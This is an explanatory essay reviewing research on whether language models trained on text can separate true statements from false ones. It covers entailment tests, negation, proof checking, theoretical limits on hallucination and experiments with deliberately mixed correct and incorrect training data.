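Real writers do not pick true sentences at random. The more realistic version assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers prefer utterances that tell the reader more and take less effort, and they see no benefit in telling the reader something that already follows from what they have said. For them the test becomes

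P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

Each side of the equation compares the probability of adding y with the probability of stopping, after x on the left and after y on the right. If x entails y, then y adds no information after either one. Only the effort of saying y affects the comparison, and it is the same in both cases, so the two sides are equal. With the settings Merrill and colleagues chose for a simulation, a writer who has said 100 is as likely to add 110 as to stop, and both sides equal 1. After 110, writers are on average 16 times as likely to add 100 as to stop, because adding 100 lets the reader know which of the two remaining worlds they mean. The left side is now 16 while the right side is 1, so 110 does not entail 100.

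In the simulation, Merrill and colleagues trained two simple models on up to 10 million texts and found that the two sides were much closer, on average, for pairs in which one sentence entailed the other. Because real language has far more possible sentences, they estimate that counting sentences in a collection about as large as GPT-3's training data would be enough to test four-word sentences, but that ten-word sentences would take about ten million such collections. In practice, the method therefore needs a model that can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

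The entailment test doesn't show which utterances are true. The table depends only on what writers believe, so it would be the same whichever of the three worlds was the actual one. But if those beliefs are mostly right, how often writers produce each utterance is also evidence about the actual world. Suppose 80 percent of the writers believe in world 1 and 10 percent in each of the others, and all of them choose at random among the utterances they believe. Then 20 percent of texts begin with 100, and only 2.5 percent with 010. The entailment test still works, because it only requires some writers to believe in each world. A learner can also tell that 100 and 011 conflict, because they never occur in the same text, so it can count every text that contains 100 as evidence against 011.

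A consistent reinterpretation could fit everything people write as well as the ordinary interpretation does. We could exchange what "Canberra" and "Sydney" name, as in the earlier table, and adjust every other word to match, so that "lies on a harbour" applies to the inland city. Every sentence would keep its truth value, so no amount of text could rule the change out. In that sense, a model trained on text cannot know which city "Canberra" names. But it doesn't need to know this to sort true sentences from false ones, because "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true either way. A reinterpretation on which most of what people write is false would matter much more, because it would change which sentences are true. Entailments cannot exclude it, so a learner has to assume that writers are usually right.

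### The entailment test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the Gricean test to models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used thousands of sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second. The test score separated entailing pairs from non-entailing pairs better than chance, and better than a comparison method based only on length. The test tended to work better for models that predicted text more accurately.

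However, it worked in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it adds nothing new, but the models generally gave it a higher probability. The predicted direction held for some special cases, such as pairs that depend on "and" or "or".

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers do. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news stories, reviews and other text for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them. These made up 0.24 to 1.88 percent of sentences, depending on the source, whereas Gricean speakers would produce a few thousandths of a percent at most. Some drew a conclusion or summed up, and others repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer who complained of finding a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon."

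These results show that training on text teaches a model something about which sentences follow from which, but not that anyone can identify entailments from the probabilities alone. The researchers needed human labels to discover that the score was reversed. Merrill and colleagues also mention an erratum to the 2022 proof. The test can mistakenly report an entailment when two sentences nearly contradict each other, though this should be rare.

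### Whether a model needs rules for "not"

A language model treats "not" like any other token that contributes to its prediction. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that this is a mistake and that logical words should have their own rules. For example, if a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7, the rule for negation should give its denial 0.3. Asher and Bhar prove that ordinary models violate such rules, and say that this leads to "strong hallucinations", which are logical errors regardless of the facts.

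A rational person's degrees of belief in a statement and its negation add up to 1. A language model instead divides probability among all the strings that could come next, so if it gives any to other strings, the probabilities of the statement and its negation add up to less than 1. Logical truths cause a similar problem. Every logical truth, such as "It is not the case that Canberra is both the capital and not the capital", should have a probability of 1, but a model cannot give a probability of 1 to several competing strings.

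The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on treating the probability of a string as a degree of belief. In the earlier invented example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" had a probability of about one in 22 million. Its negation would also have a tiny probability, because most texts are about something else. These low probabilities don't show whether the model is confused about Australia. It would be fairer to ask the model whether Canberra is the capital and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If these were 0.6 and 0.2, dividing each by their sum would give 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The model might still give an incompatible answer when asked whether it is *false* that Canberra is the capital, but that would have to be tested.

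Asher and Bhar also argue that a model will eventually make a logical error if its chain of reasoning is long enough. Each step has a probability below 1, so the probability of the whole chain falls as it gets longer. At 0.99 per step, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. But the other 0.63 includes valid arguments in different words. A model that always chooses the most probable next step will also make no mistakes as long as each step it chooses is valid, however small the chain's probability becomes. Long chains are risky if each step has a real chance of error, but the falling probability does not prove that an error is inevitable.

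Their experiments are better evidence. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in a missing word, on pairs such as "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ..." and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ...". The same word cannot be right in both sentences. In a set of 2,926 pairs, the large version of BERT gave the same word for both sentences 970 times, and the large version of RoBERTa did so 1,038 times. Further training on question answering reduced these numbers to 814 and 743.

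Asher and Bhar also asked a small version of Llama 2 whether one sentence follows from another when one or both contain a negation. The model was right 71 percent of the time on one dataset and 43 percent on another. They then used its answers only for the sentences without negation and used rules to work out the rest. This raised the scores to 80 and 72 percent.

Explicit rules helped this model a good deal, but in a simpler test, the large BERT and RoBERTa models handled negation without them. The models read that there was, or was not, a car of a certain colour and had to say whether there was one. After the training on question answering, they got every answer right. All of these models are also much weaker than current ones.

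Rules for logical words do not supply facts either. When Asher and Bhar replaced Llama's answers with correct ones for the sentences without negation, the same rules reached 94 and 96 percent, so most of the remaining errors had come from Llama's answers. Similarly, if a model gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.2, the rule for negation requires it to give the denial 0.8, which makes its probabilities coherent but still wrong.

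### A language model that supplies the interpretation

The reverse combination also works, with a language model inside a logical system. A program that reasons by formal rules can work out what follows from simple statements, but something else has to determine whether those statements are true. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a language model for this, so the model serves as the interpretation.

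For each simple statement, they prompt the model several times to verify it and several times to refute it, and take the majority answer in each case. The statement counts as true if the model verifies it and fails to refute it, and as false if the model refutes it and fails to verify it. The model can also do both or neither. In their example, it does neither for the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The date fits the history of European exploration, but Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers were there earlier.

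In classical logic, a single contradiction implies every statement, so a model that both verified and refuted something would make the whole system useless. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Its proof rules are sound, meaning that they prove only what follows from the premises, and complete, meaning that they can prove everything that follows. Allen and colleagues show that both properties still hold when the model supplies the interpretation, provided that the system stores each answer and reuses it.

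The proof is fairly short because the rules are sound under every interpretation, and the model's stored answers are one such interpretation. The proof would therefore also hold for a model that stored Sydney as the capital of Australia. Soundness guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are only as reliable as the model.

Allen and colleagues measured that reliability on 400 questions with proposed answers from each of the GPQA and SimpleQA benchmarks. The three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, gave a clear verdict on about 59 percent of the items. On those items they scored 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. When the models had to call every item true or false, they scored 0.63 and 0.66. For about 30 percent of the items, the models verified the answer and also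 refuted it. Some of these contradictions may come from the prompts, since a model that tends to do what a prompt suggests will find support for a claim when asked to verify it and objections when asked to refute it.

In an extended version of the paper, Allen and colleagues point out that formal systems have always relied on human judgement to decide which simple statements are true. A logical system does not supply its own interpretation. Someone has to look up which city is the capital, quite possibly in a book, so explicit logic cannot separate true statements about capitals from false ones.

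### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematics offers the best case for checking a model's output with a symbolic system. People or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, even if its author is unreliable.

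The formal statement may still differ from the claim its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally defined "prime" in Lean to mean "odd", the formal version would look like Goldbach's conjecture but be easy to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean's conventions can cause less obvious mismatches. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A person who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim.

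Lean cannot establish empirical facts either. Someone could define a capital as the city where parliament sits and assume that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra. Lean would then confirm that Canberra is Australia's capital, but it would also confirm that Sydney is the capital if the assumption named Sydney instead.

Computer checking covers only part of a recent release of mathematical work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions, and that many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about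 42 percent. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems, and nobody had independently verified its claims when The Free Press Journal published *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Techno-Science reports that within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A sign error is like writing "Sydney" for "Canberra", because it changes one symbol and leaves the rest of the argument looking just as convincing. A human reader can easily miss it, but Lean would reject a step that depended on it.

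Language models' proofs that pass the proof checker Lean are evidence against the view that these models can only produce plausible text. Lean does not make a proof correct, so the correct argument has to exist before Lean can accept it. Readers can use the checker to tell which proofs to trust, which matters a great deal when hundreds arrive at once, but this is separate from whether the model can write correct proofs.

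The release cannot show how often the model gets them right. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts came from that evaluation. OpenAI had disclosed even less about an earlier set of results, announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The blogger Willison (2026) noted that those results also came with Lean material, but that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without success.

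A proof that passes checking may still not be new or important. Mathematicians have to judge that from what they know of the field. Other questions, such as where John Prescott was born, have no proof to check. A model must have learned the answer from its training text or find it in a record, for instance by searching the web.

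## Facts that no pattern in the text reveals

John Prescott's birthplace is an arbitrary fact, meaning that nobody can work it out from other facts. Arbitrary facts provide the best support for the claim that a text predictor cannot tell true from false. If a model's training text never mentions a person's birthday, "4 January" and "9 March" fit everything the model has learned equally well, even if every sentence in the text is true.

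*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from a rule. Its example of an arbitrary fact is that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write it next. But a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write something false.

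A learnable rule doesn't help a model that fails to apply it. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and found the single D. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Writing out the reasoning cannot solve this problem, because the date can't be deduced. Interpreting the name cannot solve it either, since even someone who knows exactly whom the name stands for has to ask for the date or look it up.

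### Why writing is at least as hard as recognising

Kalai and colleagues prove that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They divide all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test in which a classifier has to determine whether a string is valid. Half the time the string comes from the source of the training text, and half the time it is an error picked at random, with every error equally likely.

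Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and chose among them evenly. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − V/E − δ

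V is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings and the share of real text that these strings make up.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting an error. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each comes up with probability 1/(2E). The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

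Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid strings. Valid strings come up half as often in the test as in real text, so doubling this part of the classifier's error rate gives the share of real text that it rejects. The model must give the rejected strings the same total probability, to within δ. Very little of that probability, at most V/E, can fall on valid strings, because there are at most V of them among the rejected strings and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest falls on errors. Adding the results for the two kinds of classifier error gives the theorem.

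The term V/E is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. It is 1/364 for a birthday written in a fixed format, but large for yes-or-no questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for multiple choice.

### A thousand birthdays

In an invented example, the source text consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common. There are 365 possible dates and one way of writing each statement, which makes 1,000 valid strings and 364,000 errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, but only the names of the other 200 people. It gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the others, or 1/365,000 each.

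This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all 73,000 statements, including the 200 true ones. The true ones make up a fifth of real text and therefore a tenth of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 0.1. The strings it accepts make up 0.8 of real text, and the model also gives them a total probability of 0.8, so δ is zero. According to the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7 percent. The actual rate is 19.9 percent, because 364 of every 365 statements the model makes about the 200 people are false.

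A second model has learned the same 800 birthdays and never writes about anyone else, so it makes no errors. The classifier built from it still rejects the other 200 true statements, but δ is now 0.2 because the model gives the accepted strings a total probability of 1, although they make up only 0.8 of real text. The right-hand side of the inequality falls just below zero, so the theorem no longer implies any errors.

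Training steers a model away from this solution. The first model has an average loss of 8.09 on the source text, while the second has an infinite loss because it gives some real sentences a probability of zero. Even if the second model gave the 200 people a total probability of 0.001, its loss would be 8.97. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that if δ is not zero, one can always lower the loss by scaling the probabilities of the accepted strings up or down, so a model trained close to its lowest loss should have a small δ.

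The theorem also covers errors that aren't caused by missing information. Unlike a birthday, the truth in these cases follows a pattern, but the model can't recognise it. For example, a trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. After "completely out of", it can't tell whether the sentence is about a woman or a man, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong. Another example is deciphering a securely encrypted message. A rule links the message to its encrypted form, but no efficient program can apply that rule without the key.

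### Facts that appear only once

To apply the theorem to birthdays, a developer needs to know how much real text concerns people whose birthdays are not in the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once.

This works because removing a statement from the collection removes its fact only if no other statement gives the same fact. The share of statements whose fact appears only once is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen statement would be new to someone who had read all the others. That is almost the same as the chance that the next statement will be new to someone who has read the whole collection.

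Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove the original version of the result. It says, roughly, that a model's rate of false statements about arbitrary facts is at least the share of once-seen facts in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For birthdays, it guarantees with a probability of at least 99 percent that

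error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and s is the share of them whose fact appears once. The 2 is there because each question now has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the text's only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, and the two corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015. A model with a δ of zero must therefore get at least 18 percent of birthday questions wrong, if the questions cover people in the same proportions as the text. With only 10,000 statements, the sampling correction would be 0.90, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any errors.

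In the proof, the model may memorise every birthday it has seen once. Those birthdays only indicate how many others are missing, and the unavoidable errors concern the missing ones. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that memorises everything it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate in the example would be at most 20.1 percent, so the lower limit is nearly as high as it could be.

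Language models have less reason to invent facts that appear repeatedly in their training text. Kalai and Vempala discuss references to books and articles, which models had become notorious for inventing. Nearly every published article is listed in several places, such as its author's website and various indexes, so a large collection of text should be missing few references. They conclude that models have no statistical need to invent references, and suggest that limited storage may be the cause. The same reasoning applies to the capital of Australia, which is also mentioned in many places.

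### Experiments with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They drew the number of times to repeat each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, then sampled the training data from the resulting list. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce anything from mostly repeated facts to facts that almost all appeared once.

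Their first models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 lines of film data, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 new lines. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false lines rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the share of false lines could stay so far below the share of once-seen facts.

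Bigram models are an imperfect test of the theory, because they also make errors for a simpler reason. If a co-star appears in two films, the model can begin with an actor from one film and continue with the title of the other, because the actor's name no longer affects its prediction by the time it reaches the title. It could make this mistake even if both films were in its training data.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two versions each of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birth date, hometown, college and job. These are small models that use the transformer, the design behind current language models. The share of biographies that appeared only once in the training data ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained with a lower share again made fewer false statements, and they learned faster.

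The researchers then deliberately made some models miscalibrated by repeating a few training examples. Counting about 6 percent of the examples twice halved the bigram models' rate of false lines in some cases. For the smaller T5 model, at a once-seen share of about 28 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration rose and the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40 percent, as the theory would suggest.

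But the intervention did not make the model better at telling true from false. Miao and Kearns also measured how often it wrongly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". This error rate stayed about where it had been before the intervention, while a normally trained model's kept falling slowly. The altered model made fewer false statements because it wrote more often about facts it had learned well, like the model in the birthday example that never mentions strangers. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

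The results also depended on the type of model. Repeating examples at the end of training helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models worse. Repeating them at the start improved the GPT-2 models by 8 to 10 percent but did not lower T5's final rate of false statements. The theory does not predict this difference, and GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots. The published article lists its reviewers' initials and affiliations, which match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the theory's own authors apparently reviewed this test of it.

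### Miscalibration is not enough

A model cannot avoid errors simply by giving up calibration. If the model in the birthday example assigns 1 January to all 200 strangers, its δ becomes about 0.2. The theorem then no longer guarantees errors, but nearly all the model's statements about the strangers are false.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a result that covers such models. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that were not in its training text. If the model has no information about which unseen statements are true, it can spread this probability over many of them, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. If there are at most a thousandth as many true statements as unseen ones, then with a probability of at least 90 percent, at least 99 percent of the innovation rate falls on false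 statements. More training text does not weaken this result, whereas one version of Kalai and Vempala's limit no longer constrains the model when the training text is large enough. In this framework, a model can avoid all errors only if it never writes anything new.

That conclusion may not hold for all statements, because it depends on two assumptions that Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala. One is that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. As Das and Srivastava point out, a model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it was true.

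The other assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but it fails wherever the model can learn a rule. A model may have seen neither "572 < 120523" nor "120523 < 572", but if it can compare numbers, it can identify the first as true. A model that writes a new proof and has it pass a proof checker has also produced something new without making an error. Both papers allow some variation in how likely unseen statements are to be facts, but their results are then weaker.

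Das and Srivastava tested their idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They judged about 900 generated texts themselves and also had four language models judge texts. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured how often the models wrote nonsense rather than falsehoods.

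### Detecting errors from true examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a second program could learn to detect a model's false statements from true statements alone. Their detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but is not told which world is actual. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the model would output any given statement. After each step, it must declare whether the model ever outputs a falsehood. It succeeds if its verdict is always right from some point on.

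This can be impossible, as with a model that outputs "House 1 has a red door", "House 2 has a red door" and so on for every house on an endless street. In one possible world, all the doors are red and the model makes no errors. In each of the other worlds, the doors are red only up to a certain house.

To defeat the detector, an opponent first sends it the statement about house 1 over and over. If only house 1 has a red door, the model makes errors, so a successful detector must eventually report errors. The opponent then adds the statement about house 2 and repeats both until the detector reports errors again, then adds house 3, and so on forever. Every house eventually comes up, so all the doors are red and the model makes no errors. But the detector has reported errors infinitely many times, so it never settles on the correct verdict.

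The computer scientist E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner faces the same difficulty when it tries to identify a language from correct sentences alone. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes the problem as over-generalisation. If the learner's guess is too broad, no correct sentence will contradict it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that very simple pattern-matching programs can recognise.

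Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting a model's errors is possible exactly when identifying the actual world is. If a program can identify the actual world, it can compare the model's outputs with that world's truths. For the other direction, they use the detector to test each possible world's set of truths as if it were a model's output. The true examples eventually rule out every set that leaves out a truth, and the detector rules out every set that includes a falsehood, so only the actual world's set remains.

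Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their impossibility theorem with a mistaken example, although the theorem doesn't depend on it. The "statements" are whole numbers, and the true ones are the multiples of some unknown number, such as 2. They say no detector can succeed here. But the smallest multiple of a number is the number itself, so a learner that always guesses the smallest number it has seen will eventually be right and stay right.

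A detector can overcome this difficulty if it also receives false statements labelled as false. If only the first five doors on the street are red, it will eventually receive the statement that house 6 has a red door, labelled "false". Once it confirms that the model outputs this statement, it declares from then on that the model makes errors. If all the doors are red, it never receives such a label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works whenever the possible worlds can be put in a numbered list, and they see this result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback.

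This support is limited in practice. The proof requires every false statement to be labelled eventually, so the detector only has to look statements up. It does not show that labels on some false statements would help the detector recognise others, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs. Ordinary text also differs from the setting with only true examples, because people often write that something is false, for example when correcting the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital.

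A program may also be able to write new truths without being able to identify all of them. Karbasi and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that, for any such list of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new, correct strings. With the multiples, a learner that has seen 12 can safely produce 24 and 36, because every number that divides 12 also divides them. But it avoids errors by covering less, so it may never produce 14, which could also be correct.

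### Abstaining and looking things up

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala say that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. In a later paper, Kalai and colleagues restrict the claim to base models and point out that a developer could easily build a system that never hallucinates, by combining a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator and having the system reply "I don't know" to everything else. Training on text alone does not produce such a system because it would predict text poorly.

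Calibration makes it easier to abstain well. The first model in the birthday example gives a learned birthday a probability of 1 once the person's name is fixed, and gives each possible date for a stranger 1/365. If it answered only when one date had a probability above one half, it would get 800 birthdays right and decline the other 200. The equal probabilities for a stranger show that the model has no information about which date is true. So even for arbitrary facts, a system built on a text predictor could avoid false statements without being able to tell the true date from the false ones. In practice, developers still have to train the assistant to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining by rewarding guesses.

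Looking up the answer supplies the missing information. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) list retrieval and tool use among the effective remedies, but say that hallucination persists even in state-of-the-art models. A search can also fail to find an answer. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

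*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that abstention and better calibration do not address errors that come from an incorrect internal model of the world. Kalai and colleagues allow for such errors, since their theorem covers poor models and they list false training text as a further cause. But the objection to abstention as a remedy is fair. A system that declines to answer when its probabilities are low can avoid inventing a stranger's birthday, but it will still name Sydney as Australia's capital if its training text has led it to give that answer a high probability.

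## What models learn from text that contains both truths and falsehoods

If Sobieszek and Price are right that nothing in a text shows which statements describe the actual world, a model should give true and false statements the same probability when they are equally common in its training text and written in the same style. Researchers have tested this with artificial training text, in which they know which statements are false and how often they occur. They have looked for clues to which statements are true in the pattern of the errors, the other statements in a document and the source.

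### Scattered errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring expressions and solving equations. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, the wrong solutions were coherent falsehoods, produced by applying the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

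Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one. This is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose the training text gives 14 × 6 as both 84 and 94, and the error could just as easily have been any of nine other numbers. A model may learn that half of all solutions are wrong without learning which wrong answer appeared with each problem. It then gives 84 a probability of 0.5 and each of the ten wrong answers 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as likely as 94, but the model would still write a wrong answer half the time.

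Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have produced for the problem:

share = P(correct answer) / (P(correct answer) + P(all possible wrong answers))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the text gets 50 percent no matter how many forms the error can take, so a higher share means the model favours the correct answer.

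The table gives the correct answer's share in percent for four sizes of model. Size is the number of parameters, another name for weights.

| Parameters | Random errors, counting only the one in the training text | Random errors, counting all possible ones | Coherent falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
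| 86 million | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

When Krestnikov counted all the wrong answers, only the largest model favoured the correct answer over random errors, with a share of 59.0 percent on one collection of problems and 59.4 percent on a second. Every model appears good at favouring the truth when only one wrong answer is counted.

The smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on the main collection, but this may partly be due to the measure. A model with 3.5 million parameters, trained on related problems without a false rule, still gave more than a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen. The largest model gave such answers only 0.3 percent. On the second collection, models with 12 and 26 million parameters did favour the correct answer, with shares of 57.6 and 59.0 percent. The effect is therefore well established at only one of these sizes.

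An advantage of nine points over chance is modest, but Sobieszek and Price's premise implies there should be none. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so neither frequency nor style could have favoured the correct ones. The advantage persisted when there were four random errors for every correct solution. The largest model then gave most of the probability to wrong answers overall, but it gave the correct answer 36.1 percent, although correct solutions made up only 20 percent of the text.

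These results may not carry over to arbitrary facts. Correct answers in mathematics follow rules that a model can learn, but for birthplaces it has to rely on repetition. If several independent pages name different wrong towns, each wrong town appears only once, while the true one recurs. Repetition can't help when a birthplace appears on only one page.

### Falsehoods that follow a rule

No model in the table favoured the correct answer over coherent falsehoods. The shares were slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which made them more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, had shares between 49.3 and 50.7 percent.

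Krestnikov found the same thing with paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the altered half of the training text, every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and other names changed just as consistently, so all the connections between sentences stayed intact. The models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in 45.9 to 48.7 percent of cases.

When falsehoods are coherent, the model prefers whichever version is more common in its training text. It preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Sobieszek and Price's prediction was right for falsehoods of this kind.

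Another experiment tested whether it matters that a model can predict which error will occur. The false answer was the correct answer plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In one version of the text, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of the ten to add. Krestnikov compared this with errors drawn at random, counting the same set of possible wrong answers in both cases.

Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer a share of 54.5 to 56.8 percent when the errors were random, but only 43.1 to 44.7 percent when a single digit determined them. When two or three digits determined the errors, which is harder to learn, the share was just under 50 percent. One rule depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it. With that rule, the share was 53.2 to 56.1 percent, about the same as with random errors. So an error that follows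 a rule is as easy to filter out as a random one if the model can't learn the rule.

The share can fall below 50 percent even when a model prefers the correct answer to the falsehood. In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65.1 percent of the probability and the falsehood had 34.9 percent, but the other wrong answers brought the share down. The models' arithmetic predictions may simply have become less certain, and Krestnikov's saved data cannot rule this out.

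Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown the explanation that the preprint's title suggests, which is that correct answers are easier to compress because one rule produces them all, while each random error has to be stored separately. If so, models should favor the truth more when a false rule takes more memory to store. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. As the rule got longer, the correct answer's share of the probability rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when measured against only the false answer in the training text, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent when measured against all the answers the rule could have given. The models had become less able to predict which false answer would come up, so they spread their probability over more of them without preferring the truth more strongly.

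An earlier version of the preprint made the same mistake with a text that contained several competing false rules. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference grows with the length of the false rule, that it exists at every size, and that coherent falsehoods do worse than chance. Compression remains a possible explanation, but these experiments do not support it over others.

The false rule that stored only one number is also an exception to the main finding. Although the rule is perfectly consistent, the correct answer still had a 55.6 percent share against it in the largest model. This may be partly because the rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Some coherent falsehoods may therefore be easier to filter out than others.

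### Statements in the same document

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a person who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also write that the earth is flat. If this pattern holds, a model can predict text better by keeping track of whether a document has been accurate so far.

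Researchers have studied this in a very simple artificial world. Each text consists of two statements, and each statement pairs a subject with an attribute, as "the capital of France" goes with "Paris". Both attributes are correct in a certain proportion of texts, and in the rest both are chosen at random from the list of all attributes.

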